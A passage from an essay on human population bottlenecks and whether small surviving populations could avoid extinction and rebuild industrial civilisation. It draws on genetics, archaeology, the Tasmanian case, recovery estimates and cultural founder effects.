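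The benchmark matters because Deng and colleagues used mushi to find their smoother history. If mushi miscalculates the spectrum, that history may not fit as well as they thought. But even calculating each history's spectrum perfectly would not settle whether two histories have nearly the same spectrum.

The recovery test shows that FitCoal can find a real bottleneck, but that does not explain the false positive that Deng and colleagues reported. A medical test that detects every case of a disease can still give positive results for healthy people. It is also unsurprising that mushi can miss a sharp bottleneck, at least with the settings that Deng and colleagues chose, which penalise sudden changes.

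Zhou and colleagues also cite fossils, the ancient climate and a later increase in brain size. These fit the proposed date, but they would fit a milder decline about as well. Our ancestors' numbers may well have fallen around 900,000 years ago, but the evidence that they fell as low as 1,280 is weak at present because it depends heavily on one method whose reliability is in dispute.

### Two ancestral populations

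All the histories so far assume a single population, but a divided one can leave similar traces in DNA. Lineages in two separate populations cannot merge until we trace them back to the population both came from. A long separation therefore delays merging, just as a large population does. For any history of one population growing and shrinking, there is a history of separate populations of constant size in which pairs of lineages merge at exactly the same rate.

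Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found a way to distinguish the two by looking at how the time to the common ancestor changes along a person's genome. This pattern depends on whether the ancestral population was divided. They analysed one genome from each of 26 present-day populations, and a divided ancestral population fitted much better in every case. In their best model, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. One contributed about 80 per cent of our ancestry and the other about 20 per cent.

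The larger contributor went through a severe bottleneck just after the separation and then gradually grew. Cousins and colleagues could not fit the data nearly as well without this bottleneck. They think it may be a founder effect, caused by a small group moving away from the rest. It is more than half a million years older than the bottleneck Hu and colleagues propose, so it does not confirm their result.

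Such an event would be much less alarming than the near-extinction of everyone. The other population had an Ne of about 39,000, averaged over the 26 analyses. If the small group had died out, human evolution would have taken a different course, but it would not necessarily have ended. Even if the later bottleneck was as severe as Hu and colleagues believe, *Homo erectus* was living in East Asia at the time and probably did not contribute to our ancestry.

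The model also makes simplifying assumptions, allowing only one separation and one merger and keeping the second population at a constant size. Cousins and colleagues think the real history was very likely more complicated. But they have separate evidence for the division. The parts of our genome that they trace to the larger contributor are more similar to Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA than the rest is, as one would expect if Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct group of humans) came from that population. The program identified those parts without using any Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA.

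### The Toba eruption

In a better-known story, the near-extinction came much later. About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano in Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the past two million years. The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed in 1998 that it caused a volcanic winter that killed most of the people alive at the time, which would help explain why humans today are so genetically similar.

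The story appears in writing on existential risk. *The Survival of Humanity*, an opinion piece from Scientific American's former blog network, says that humanity "literally teetered on the brink of extinction" and that, by some estimates, only about five hundred women who could have children were left. It uses the eruption to argue that a few quiet centuries are no reason to dismiss the risk of extinction.

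But a short disaster cannot explain our low diversity. Five hundred women and five hundred men have an Ne of 1,000. A population that stayed at that size for forty generations, or about a thousand years, would have kept 98 per cent of its heterozygosity. Losing half would have taken about 1,400 generations, or some 35,000 years, while a volcanic winter would have lasted a few years or decades. A simpler explanation for the especially low diversity of non-Africans is that the small group that left Africa carried only part of the species' variation.

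This argument removes one reason for believing the story but doesn't disprove it, because a brief crash could have left little trace in heterozygosity. Archaeology provides more direct evidence against the story. At Jwalapuram in southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported in 2007 finding similar stone tools below and above a thick layer of Toba ash, though nobody knows for certain which human species made them. Eugene Smith and colleagues found microscopic glass from the eruption at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, and reported in 2018 that people had kept living there throughout. In East Africa, sediment from Lake Malawi contains Toba ash but shows no marked cooling at that time.

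Archaeological sites in both India and South Africa show people carrying on after the Toba eruption much as they had before. A few sites cannot rule out heavy losses elsewhere, but finding this in both places would be a remarkable coincidence if only a thousand adults had been left in the world. Toba is therefore a poor example of a near-extinction, and the case for taking existential risk seriously does not depend on it.

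### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals went through a bottleneck, recovered and then disappeared. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) adds ten new sequences of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, to 49 published ones. Earlier Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages. Of the 22 sequenced late Neanderthals, who lived between about 57,000 and 40,000 years ago, 20 belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago.

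Archaeological sites show a similar pattern. From about 80,000 years ago, Neanderthal sites were spread over a smaller area, and between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago they were densest in southern France. Later sites are spread over most of western Eurasia again. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that a cold period confined many Neanderthals to southwestern France, and that their descendants' maternal lineages later replaced nearly all the others in Europe.

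After this recovery, Ne began to fall rapidly about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. The Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, having survived for more than 20,000 years after the new lineage began to spread. The low diversity left by the first bottleneck may have made them more vulnerable to whatever killed them, but the study does not test this.

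Mitochondrial DNA behaves like a single gene, so it is a less reliable guide to population size than a whole genome. Fotiadou and colleagues acknowledge that Neanderthals might have lost most of their maternal lineages without a sudden fall in numbers, because their population was always small. They think more whole genomes are needed to show how far one population replaced the others.

Neanderthals vanished at about the time modern humans were spreading through Europe, and many researchers think modern humans were responsible. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Krijn Vaesen and colleagues (2019) asked whether Neanderthals could have died out simply because there were so few of them. They simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, without competition from modern humans. Inbreeding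 alone wiped out only the smallest populations. Allee effects, the disadvantages of living in a small population, such as difficulty finding a mate, could wipe out populations of up to 1,000. Inbreeding, Allee effects and random fluctuations in births and deaths together could wipe out populations of every size they tested.

These simulations show that Neanderthals could have died out even if modern humans played no part, but not that they did. The results also depend on how strong the Allee effects are. For survivors of a future catastrophe, the most important assumption is that the population stays small for thousands of years. Survivors who multiplied steadily would escape most of these dangers within about a century. The simulations are more relevant to survivors whose numbers never grow, perhaps because the land cannot feed more people.

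### Why survivors should not trust their own record

Our ancestors' survival tells us less about x than it seems to, because only lineages that survived can study their own past. If ten human species each went through a severe bottleneck, on average one would survive with x at 90 per cent, and nine with x at 10 per cent. In either case, geneticists in a surviving species would find that their ancestors had survived, so they could not conclude from this that x was low. This is survivorship bias, which also affects the evidence from founder populations such as the Pingelapese.

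Some philosophers would resist this conclusion. Under the self-indication assumption, we should treat our existence as evidence for theories on which more people like us exist. Nine species survive when x is low and only one when it is high, so our existence would favour a low x. The principle is controversial, partly because it would also make us almost certain of any theory on which the universe contains an enormous number of people, before we looked for any other evidence.

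Even without that principle, the length of a bottleneck is some evidence of how high the risk of extinction was. If the risk were 1 per cent a century, a population would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of lasting 117,000 years. At 0.1 per cent a century, the chance would be about 31 per cent. At the higher risk, most surviving lineages would be ones whose bottlenecks happened to be short. A very long bottleneck in a lineage's past would therefore be a reason to think that the risk had been much lower than 1 per cent a century.

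So if Hu and colleagues are right, several thousand hunter-gatherers can probably last for a very long time. That would favour the lower end of the 10 to 60 per cent range that the previous section gave for x with 10,000 survivors, but only modestly, because the people of 900,000 years ago already knew how to live off the land, whereas most survivors of a modern catastrophe would have to learn.

Other human species provide evidence without this bias, since we can observe their extinction. Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, and only ours is left. Large brains, stone tools and fire did not guarantee survival. But we cannot estimate x by counting these extinctions, because our own species may have caused some of them, and the survivors of a global catastrophe would have no rival human species.

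## Would a small surviving population rebuild a technological society?

Nearly all human societies before the last few centuries lasted a long time without industrializing. Survivors of a bottleneck might do the same. In the formula, s is the probability that they survive but never rebuild.

The number of survivors needed depends on the task. A few hundred people living close together can probably survive. Preserving difficult skills may take several thousand, at least if people learn only by watching one another. Modern industry and science need far more, because they depend on thousands of specialised trades and on materials from every continent. Nobody has worked out the minimum population needed to sustain them. Great Britain had roughly ten million people when it industrialised, and it traded with many millions more.

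Even if the survivors fall short of these numbers, their descendants may multiply and reach them. A collapse would therefore be permanent only if something kept the population too small, or its knowledge too limited, to rebuild.

### How small groups lose skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how a group's size affects its skills. Imagine N people who all try to learn net-making from the best net-maker they know. Most end up worse than their teacher, because it is hard to tell from watching which details matter. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. In each generation, the average level of skill changes by

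−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. The logarithm of N appears because the best of a thousand learners is likely to be further above average than the best of ten. Skill improves only if N is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

A fairly simple skill, with α/β equal to 5, needs only about 80 learners to maintain it. A skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,700, so 4,000 learners would slowly improve it and 800 would slowly lose it. The decline stops when people fall back on methods simple enough for a group of their size to pass on. These ratios are illustrative, and Henrich hoped archaeologists would measure real ones by experiment.

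N includes everyone who meets often enough to learn from one another, even if they live in different groups. Ten thousand survivors who trade with and visit one another would keep more skills than the same number in isolated villages. Henrich also allows for people who usually copy their parents and only occasionally copy the best practitioner. This slows any gain or loss of skill but doesn't change the threshold.

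### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. Henrich estimates that any one skill had 800 to 1,000 learners, excluding children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different crafts. The Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

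Archaeologists have found signs that the Tasmanians once made more kinds of tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record, and so do fish bones. The islanders also seem to have lost the ability to make warm clothing, perhaps because they had used bone tools to sew it. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, became finer over the same period, as the model predicts.

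Other researchers have explained these changes without assuming that Tasmanians lost any skills. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre on the skin might protect people from the weather better than clothing. Allen argued that it made sense to give up fish where people could hunt seals and mutton birds. Bassett doubts that Tasmanians ever fished, since the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

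Henrich replies to Bassett that seal bones continue to appear in the archaeological record after fish bones disappear. In response to the other two, he points to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh as Tasmania's and people lived on similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and good canoes, so such technology was evidently worth having in a cold, wet place. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

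The comparison makes it hard to believe that Tasmanians simply had no use for all these tools. It is weaker evidence that population size caused the loss, because the two places differ in other ways and nobody knows α or β for any of the lost skills. Some researchers have little confidence that population size explains this or other changes in the archaeological record. Henrich cites a few more cases. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. In the Pacific, the Torres Islanders lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, though they almost certainly still needed them.

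Tasmania suggests a low x but possibly a high s. Four thousand people survived there for ten thousand years without outside help, but they developed neither farming nor industry. The much larger population of mainland Australia didn't develop them either, so small numbers can't be the whole reason.

Survivors of a modern catastrophe would have books, which would lower α because learners could look up which details matter. But modern skills belong to specialists. Perhaps half the adults in Tasmania tried to make a good spear, while a community of 10,000 survivors might train only ten people to make glass. N for glass-making would then be ten, and the skill would last only if α/β were below about 2.9. A small group would probably retain literacy, farming and basic hygiene, but lose most of the trades that depend on long practice.

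### What survivors would start with

The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to the video series A Happier World's summary of his chapter on collapse, if 99 per cent of people died, about as many would remain as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike the people of 2500 BC, the survivors would have machines to take apart, and they would probably include some engineers and chemists.

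A Happier World also gives examples of societies that recovered. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and nowhere else would be intact after a global catastrophe. Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome did not regain its peak ancient population until the 1930s.

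Rodriguez, whose estimates of early survival appear above, studied the later stages in a separate draft, which Dartnell supervised. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and later published it with a warning that parts are likely to be substantially wrong. It is still the most detailed treatment of the question.

Even survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering could use some of what earlier people left behind. Seed vaults hold the most important crops, which the first farmers had to breed from wild plants. Survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities long before they relearned how to smelt ore. A long, precise metal screw is extremely hard to cut by hand and took two or three centuries to perfect, but anyone who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to make more. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

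Her case depends most on written knowledge. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in a dry climate can last for centuries. In 1945, the president of Harvard was worried enough about nuclear war to ask his librarian about microfilming a record of civilisation and burying ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they thought university towns would not be bombed.

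Surviving objects are much less useful without instructions. People could see the Pantheon throughout the Middle Ages, but the knowledge of how to build in concrete was mostly lost until 1824. A speaker in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* says that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. Similarly, books help only people who can read them and have enough food to spare time for study. If the survivors' grandchildren stopped learning to read, or their language changed, even a perfectly preserved library might be of little use to them. Most books also don't record the practical know-how of someone who has run a blast furnace for years.

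### Was the industrial revolution a fluke?

People began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, once the climate became warm and stable. Rodriguez takes this as good evidence that farming would return wherever the climate allowed it.

Industry has arisen independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. We can infer little from this about how likely industrialisation was, because it spread so fast that no other society had time to industrialise separately. Some historians think other societies came close. China under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, and its harvests grew faster than its population. This growth stalled in the thirteenth century.

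If a large market is enough to start industrialisation, Song China came close, and survivors' descendants would probably industrialise eventually. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives more weight to culture, particularly the habit among European scholars and craftsmen of sharing and testing useful knowledge. If that habit arose by a rare accident, survivors' descendants might farm for tens of thousands of years before anything like it arose again, though they might instead inherit it from us.

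Rodriguez guesses that, if we could rerun history many times, industry would appear on average about 10,000 years after farming, or 90,000 years on a pessimistic view. She then estimates how much faster or slower this would happen after a collapse.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
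| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |

Together, these estimates multiply to make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic view. The result depends mainly on the estimated effect of institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. Rodriguez calls that estimate very speculative. Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so rebuilding could take longer than it did originally.

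A slow recovery leaves more time for something to go wrong. If rebuilding takes T years on average and the risk of extinction is r a year, the chance of rebuilding before extinction is roughly

1/(1 + rT)

Rodriguez's results fit this formula. She takes r from the survival of the genus *Homo*, which implies a natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century. From this she estimates a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. The table adds two higher levels of risk.

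| Average time to rebuild | 0.01% risk a century | 0.1% a century | 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 3,000 years | 99.7% | 97% | 77% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 77% | 25% |

The left-hand column is too optimistic for a few thousand people, who are easier to wipe out than a species spread over several continents. It may be about right once they have multiplied and spread. Disasters that kill only part of the population could also set back a recovery repeatedly without ending it. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is less sure there are enough to rebuild many times.

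### Fuel and climate

Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, which people tolerated because coal was cheap. Dartnell asks, in an Aeon essay reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), whether people without easily mined coal would ever get to test such wasteful prototypes. Another excerpt from the essay, *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, notes that mirrors that concentrate sunlight can drive some industrial processes but can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Industry therefore has to burn something, though it could burn wood or charcoal instead of coal.

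Rodriguez expects fuel shortages to slow recovery without preventing it. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and survivors could make a lot of it in wooded country, especially if the population were small. Some coal also remains near the surface. In 2018, a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. This coal would help only survivors who lived near such a mine or could transport what they dug. A Happier World warns that easily reached coal is disappearing rapidly, and that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it.

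Wind and water could supply part of the energy. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of all kinds of energy a year, so one windmill would support little more than one person at that standard. But survivors would need less energy per person than that to make steel, print books and run a few laboratories. A fuel shortage therefore seems more likely to make industry small and slow than to prevent it.

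*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a forum post, compares easily reached resources to low-hanging apples. One reader of the post points out that depleting them makes it harder to rebuild the technology for reaching the rest, but matters little once people have that technology. In terms of the formula, depletion raises s much more than d. Some people have considered buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground for a later civilisation. By one rough estimate, saving an extra 1 per cent of the world's coal would cost about $500 billion, and doubling all the fossil fuel left would reduce the risk of permanent collapse by only a twentieth.

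Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than when she wrote the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If survivors had to wait 200,000 years before they could farm, they would have only about an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long, even at the very low extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year.

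MacAskill is less worried, writing that it is hard to see how extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation (quoted and criticised in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022). He expects richer countries to adapt and farmland to open up further north. But survivors of a collapse would lack much of the machinery, trade and plant breeding that rich countries rely on to adapt, and new farmland in the far north would help them only if they could reach it. Warming seems unlikely to end farming everywhere, but it could confine farming to regions where few people had survived.

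### Would the population grow back?

A population that grows steadily can recover from very low numbers surprisingly fast. The table shows how long it would take to reach one billion. A growth rate of 0.1 per cent a year is close to that of the world population between 1000 and 1500.

| Survivors | At 1% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,160 years | 11,500 years |
| 1 million | 690 years | 6,900 years |
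| 80 million | 250 years | 2,500 years |

*Population After a Catastrophe* gives a reason to doubt that the population would grow quickly. People's ideas about family size change slowly, so a woman who had planned to have one or two children would not want five just because industry had collapsed. Births would probably rise for a time as contraceptives ran out, pensions disappeared and more children died. But if society redeveloped quickly, birth rates would soon fall again, and the population would peak well below the ten billion or so that forecasters now expect. In the paper's example, where the population falls to one billion, full recovery would take about four surviving children per woman for three generations.

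A lower population peak would leave less time to deal with a long-term decline. At 1.66 children per woman, the level in Geruso and Spears's projection, a population with low child mortality shrinks by about a fifth each generation. It would take about 300 years to fall from ten billion to one billion. If a catastrophe left one billion people with the same birth rate, they would have about 300 fewer years to find a remedy, and fewer researchers to look for one.

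Persistently low fertility would endanger a small group within a few generations. If 10,000 survivors had 1.66 children per woman and only 70 per cent of the children grew up, about 1,100 people would be left after four generations. Low fertility would therefore raise the risk of extinction (x) more than the risk of stagnation (s), because the group would probably die out before stagnation became the problem.

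The historical evidence for either side is limited. Births can surge after a disaster, but not reliably. After the Black Death, Europe's population took a long time to recover, partly because the plague kept returning. In China, births fell during the famine of 1959 to 1961 and rose sharply afterwards, but within a decade fertility was falling fast, from 5.7 children per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1980. Ireland's population kept shrinking for generations after the famine of the 1840s, largely through emigration, with no clear sign of a jump in births.

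None of these societies had low birth rates before their disasters, which makes them poor tests of whether low fertility would persist. The baby boom may be a better test. In the United States, fertility rose from a little over two children per woman in the 1930s to more than three and a half in the late 1950s, so a modern society's preferences can change within a generation. But that rise came with prosperity, which survivors would not have, and the boom lasted only about twenty years.

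The argument that fertility would stay low permanently is weakest for the most severe collapses. *Population After a Catastrophe* accepts that people who fell back to a pre-industrial state would probably have large families again. Their grandchildren would grow up among farmers, with no memory of a time when two children was normal. Low fertility is a greater threat to a population of several hundred million that keeps enough medicine, schooling and contraception to keep wanting small families.

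### Does progress depend on population?

Geruso and Spears argue that technological progress depends on the number of people, because more people have more ideas. If so, the small population left by a collapse could stay small, since it would make few discoveries and produce little surplus food. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden also warn that populations do not automatically return to the rapid growth of recent centuries.

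This leads some people to think that preventing irrecoverable collapse may be more important than preventing extinction. The loss would be almost as great, and an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war seems more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. The conclusion follows if recovery is unlikely, but a link between population and progress is not enough to show that it is.

Survivors would have much less to discover than their ancestors did. It took many people to find out that germs cause disease, but one literate person can teach the idea to a village. A small population slows new discoveries much more than it slows relearning old ones. But putting old discoveries to use still takes enough workers, and a town of 5,000 could not make computer chips however many textbooks it had.

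The other reason is that a small population can grow. World population was once far below 80 million, and our ancestors still reached the industrial age, though it took them thousands of years. Slow progress would only delay recovery unless something also stopped growth. Rodriguez describes one possible trap: farmers who produce barely enough to eat can't risk trying new methods, so harvests never improve. She thinks books would get survivors out of it, since they could read about crop rotation and fertiliser instead of having to experiment. Low fertility could be another trap, but mainly for the larger and more developed populations that are furthest from losing their industry. For collapse to be permanent, some such trap would have to hold in every part of the world.

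### How likely is it that survivors never rebuild?

Published guesses at the chance that survivors would never rebuild are mostly low. The main estimates in Rodriguez's draft are 3 per cent or less, though she has since become more pessimistic. The rough calculation about coal mines assumed 5 per cent. Haydn Belfield, who has written on collapse and recovery, says in a comment on A Happier World's summary that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He is more concerned about the values of a rebuilt world. These people know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

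The guesses also lump together very different numbers of survivors, so the table below separates them. The middle column is a judgement that assumes the survivors get through the early dangers, and the last column combines it with the ranges for x given earlier. With hundreds of millions of survivors, x is small enough to ignore.

| Survivors worldwide | Chance of never rebuilding, if they do not die out first | Resulting range for s |
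|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–50% | 4–45% |
| 1 million | 5–30% | 4–30% |
| Hundreds of millions | 1–15% | 1–15% |

Ten thousand people would lose most industrial skills within a generation or two, and their descendants would need many centuries of growth before they could use those skills again. The upper figure allows for the possibility that literacy dies out and the first industrial revolution was a fluke. The lower figure assumes some communities keep books, crops and contact with their neighbours. At the low end, s is no higher for 10,000 people than for a million because so many of the smaller populations would die out first.

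A million survivors could include several regional societies of tens of thousands each, large enough to keep schools, metalworking and simple medicine. A million people near farmland, scrap metal and surface coal would have far better prospects than a million in scattered mountain villages.

With hundreds of millions alive, some regions would probably never stop generating electricity or training engineers. Permanent collapse would then require something that affected all of those regions, such as a lasting change in climate or a worldwide decline in births. Parfit was probably right to assume that his eighty million survivors, who fall between the last two rows, would recover. Even a million people would have a 56 per cent chance of rebuilding on the least favourable figures, which are a 20 per cent chance of dying out and, if they survive, a 30 per cent chance of never rebuilding.

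## What would be lost even if the survivors rebuilt?

A long delay, scarcer coal or a worse climate could add to d, the share of the future's value lost even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt power stations and universities. The cultural part of d is the hardest to judge. The whole new civilisation would have grown out of a few surviving communities, whose languages, religions, institutions and values might shape everyone who came after them. The result might or might not be worse than what humanity would otherwise have had.

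### Cultural founder effects

Founder effects occur in culture as well as in genes. Suppose a religion has eight million followers, or one person in a thousand. If a thousand people survive at random, the chance that none of them follows it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. A lone believer can seldom keep a religion going, and if it takes at least five, the chance that the religion disappears is above 99 per cent. With 10,000 random survivors, that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

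Real survivors would probably come from a few places. Suppose all eight million followers live in one region with 1 per cent of the world's population, where they make up a tenth of the inhabitants. If the thousand survivors all come from a single region of that size, there is a 99 per cent chance that they come from a different region and none follows the religion, and a 1 per cent chance that they come from this one and about a hundred do. The average number of believers is still one, but the religion now almost always either vanishes or becomes about a hundred times as common.

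Even a larger group of survivors could lose the smallest traditions. About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. A language with 8,000 speakers is spoken by about one person in a million, so even a million random survivors would have a 37 per cent chance of including no speaker.

Culture can also change much faster than genes, because people learn from others besides their parents. One survivor could persuade a whole village to adopt a new belief within a few years, whereas a gene takes many generations to spread. People can also abandon the customs they were raised with. The founders' culture might therefore take over completely or fade quickly, and only evidence from real settlements can show which is more likely.

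### First effective settlement

The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed in *The Cultural Geography of the United States* (1973) that the first people to establish a lasting society in a territory have a decisive influence on its later culture, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". He called this the doctrine of first effective settlement. Saint-Andre's *The Anglosphere in America* reproduces the passage, in which Zelinsky says a few score colonists can matter more than tens of thousands of immigrants who arrive generations later. He compares this to founder effects in biology.

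Zelinsky also stresses that the settlers of North America were not a representative sample of Europeans. They were mostly young adults, and more of them were men. Quakers, Mennonites, Presbyterians and other religious minorities were heavily over-represented, and nearly all the French settlers in the American colonies were Protestants. The survivors of a catastrophe could be just as unusual. They might be islanders, submarine crews, or people rich or fearful enough to have built a bunker.

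Part of the explanation, according to *Settler Colonies*, is that emigrants from similar backgrounds tend to take their social hierarchies, political institutions and laws for granted and carry them to the new place. They still have to adapt these institutions, so a colony never exactly copies the society it came from.

The economist Joanne Haddad (2023), in *Settlers and Norms*, tested the doctrine on American counties founded between 1850 and 1940. She classified early settlers by how many women had paid jobs in their birthplaces, and by whether women there could own property and keep their earnings. In counties where more settlers came from places with favourable attitudes to women, more women had paid jobs, both soon after the founding and recently. Residents of these counties today are also more likely to tell pollsters that women should take part in work and public life.

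Haddad then compared new counties on land that had not been part of any county before with new counties that had split off from already densely populated ones. The settlers' origins predicted women's employment only in the counties on new land. She also found that the culture of later arrivals mattered much less than that of the first settlers. Both results fit Zelinsky's doctrine, because the split-off counties already had a culture when they were formed.

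People choose where to settle, so a county might have attracted a certain kind of settler because it already offered women more work. Haddad adjusts for local economic conditions and uses a statistical technique meant to isolate cultural differences among settlers that do not result from such choices, but she cannot rule out every hidden cause. Living conditions can also shape a new society's values. She cites Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, who found more individualism and more opposition to redistribution in counties that had spent longer on the American frontier. After a catastrophe, the survivors' culture would reflect years of scarcity as well as their earlier beliefs.

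The founders' influence might be stronger after a bottleneck than it was in America, since no immigrants would arrive. But the counties Haddad studied are at most about 170 years old. Her results make it plausible that survivors would shape their great-great-grandchildren's attitudes, but give little idea of how much of that influence would remain after three thousand years.

### The sounds of languages

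Atkinson (2011), in *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion*, claimed to have found founder effects in language that have lasted for more than 50,000 years. Atkinson counted the phonemes in 504 languages. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, like the *d* and *t* in "bad" and "bat". Languages in Africa tend to have the most, and those in South America and Oceania the fewest. Atkinson proposed that each time a small group left to settle new land, its language lost a few phonemes, and that these losses accumulated as people moved further from Africa. By Atkinson's own figures, the pattern is much weaker in language than in genes. Distance from Africa explains 19 per cent of the variation in the number of phonemes, after adjusting for how many people speak each language, and 80 to 85 per cent of the variation in neutral genetic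 diversity.

Critics soon questioned the data, the method and the mechanism. Cysouw, Dediu and Moran (2012), in *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, point out that Atkinson used a coarse database that gives too much weight to vowels and tones. In a more detailed database, after similar adjustments, the languages with the most phonemes are in North America. When they applied Atkinson's method to other features of language, it placed the origins of those features all over the world. They also found that the link between population and number of phonemes appears only when the sample includes languages with more than 100,000 speakers, and no language had that many until long after people had settled most of the world.

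Keith Hunley, Claire Bowern and Meghan Healy compared phonemes in 725 languages with genetic data from 100 populations. The genetic data fitted every prediction of the founder model, but the phonemes violated most of them. They think phonemes change so fast that any trace of an ancient founder effect would soon disappear, according to the abstract and extracts in Language Log's *Phonemic SFE disconfirmed*. Atkinson has replied that the number of phonemes is fairly stable within language families.

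Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018), in *A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity based on phonemic loss*, simulated hunter-gatherers spreading from a single origin and losing phonemes wherever population density was low. The simulations reproduced the observed pattern of phonemic diversity and showed that it could remain visible even 300,000 years later, contrary to the claim that such a trace could not last. But the researchers accept that there is no direct proof that sparse populations lose phonemes, as the simulations assume.

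The dispute is unresolved, though the critics' case seems stronger. Even if Atkinson is right, the loss he describes would add almost nothing to d. Hawaiian has very few phonemes, but its speakers can say anything that speakers of other languages can. The study would matter mainly as evidence that an accident of settlement can leave a trace for tens of thousands of years.

### Why variety might matter

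Different cultures have solved different problems. In the 1970s, the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou and her colleagues developed the malaria drug artemisinin with the help of a fourth-century text on sweet wormwood. If a bottleneck destroyed many such traditions, later researchers would have fewer clues. But a civilisation with modern chemistry could probably find a malaria drug another way, so the loss would mostly delay the discovery.

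Variety does not always help a society prosper either. The economist Fabio Schiantarelli and two co-authors found that output tended to be higher in American counties with a greater mix of ancestries, but lower where inhabitants differed more in attitudes such as trust. A mix of skills and contacts may be useful, but people who do not trust one another find it harder to work together. A few communities with similar customs might therefore rebuild faster than a more varied population of the same size.

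A stronger argument is that variety protects against moral mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjection of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks. Even the victims often did not see these arrangements as wrong. Moral change tends to begin with a minority. Nine of the twelve founders of the committee that began campaigning against the British slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, although Quakers made up less than 1 per cent of the British population. A thousand British survivors of a disaster in 1750 might have included only a handful of Quakers, and fifty would probably have included none.

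Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if only a minority of people hold the right moral view, they might still bring about a very good future by compromising with everyone else, without persuading them. For example, they might give up resources they care little about in return for a ban on a practice they consider terrible. If a bottleneck eliminated that minority, nobody would propose such a trade until someone arrived at the same view again.

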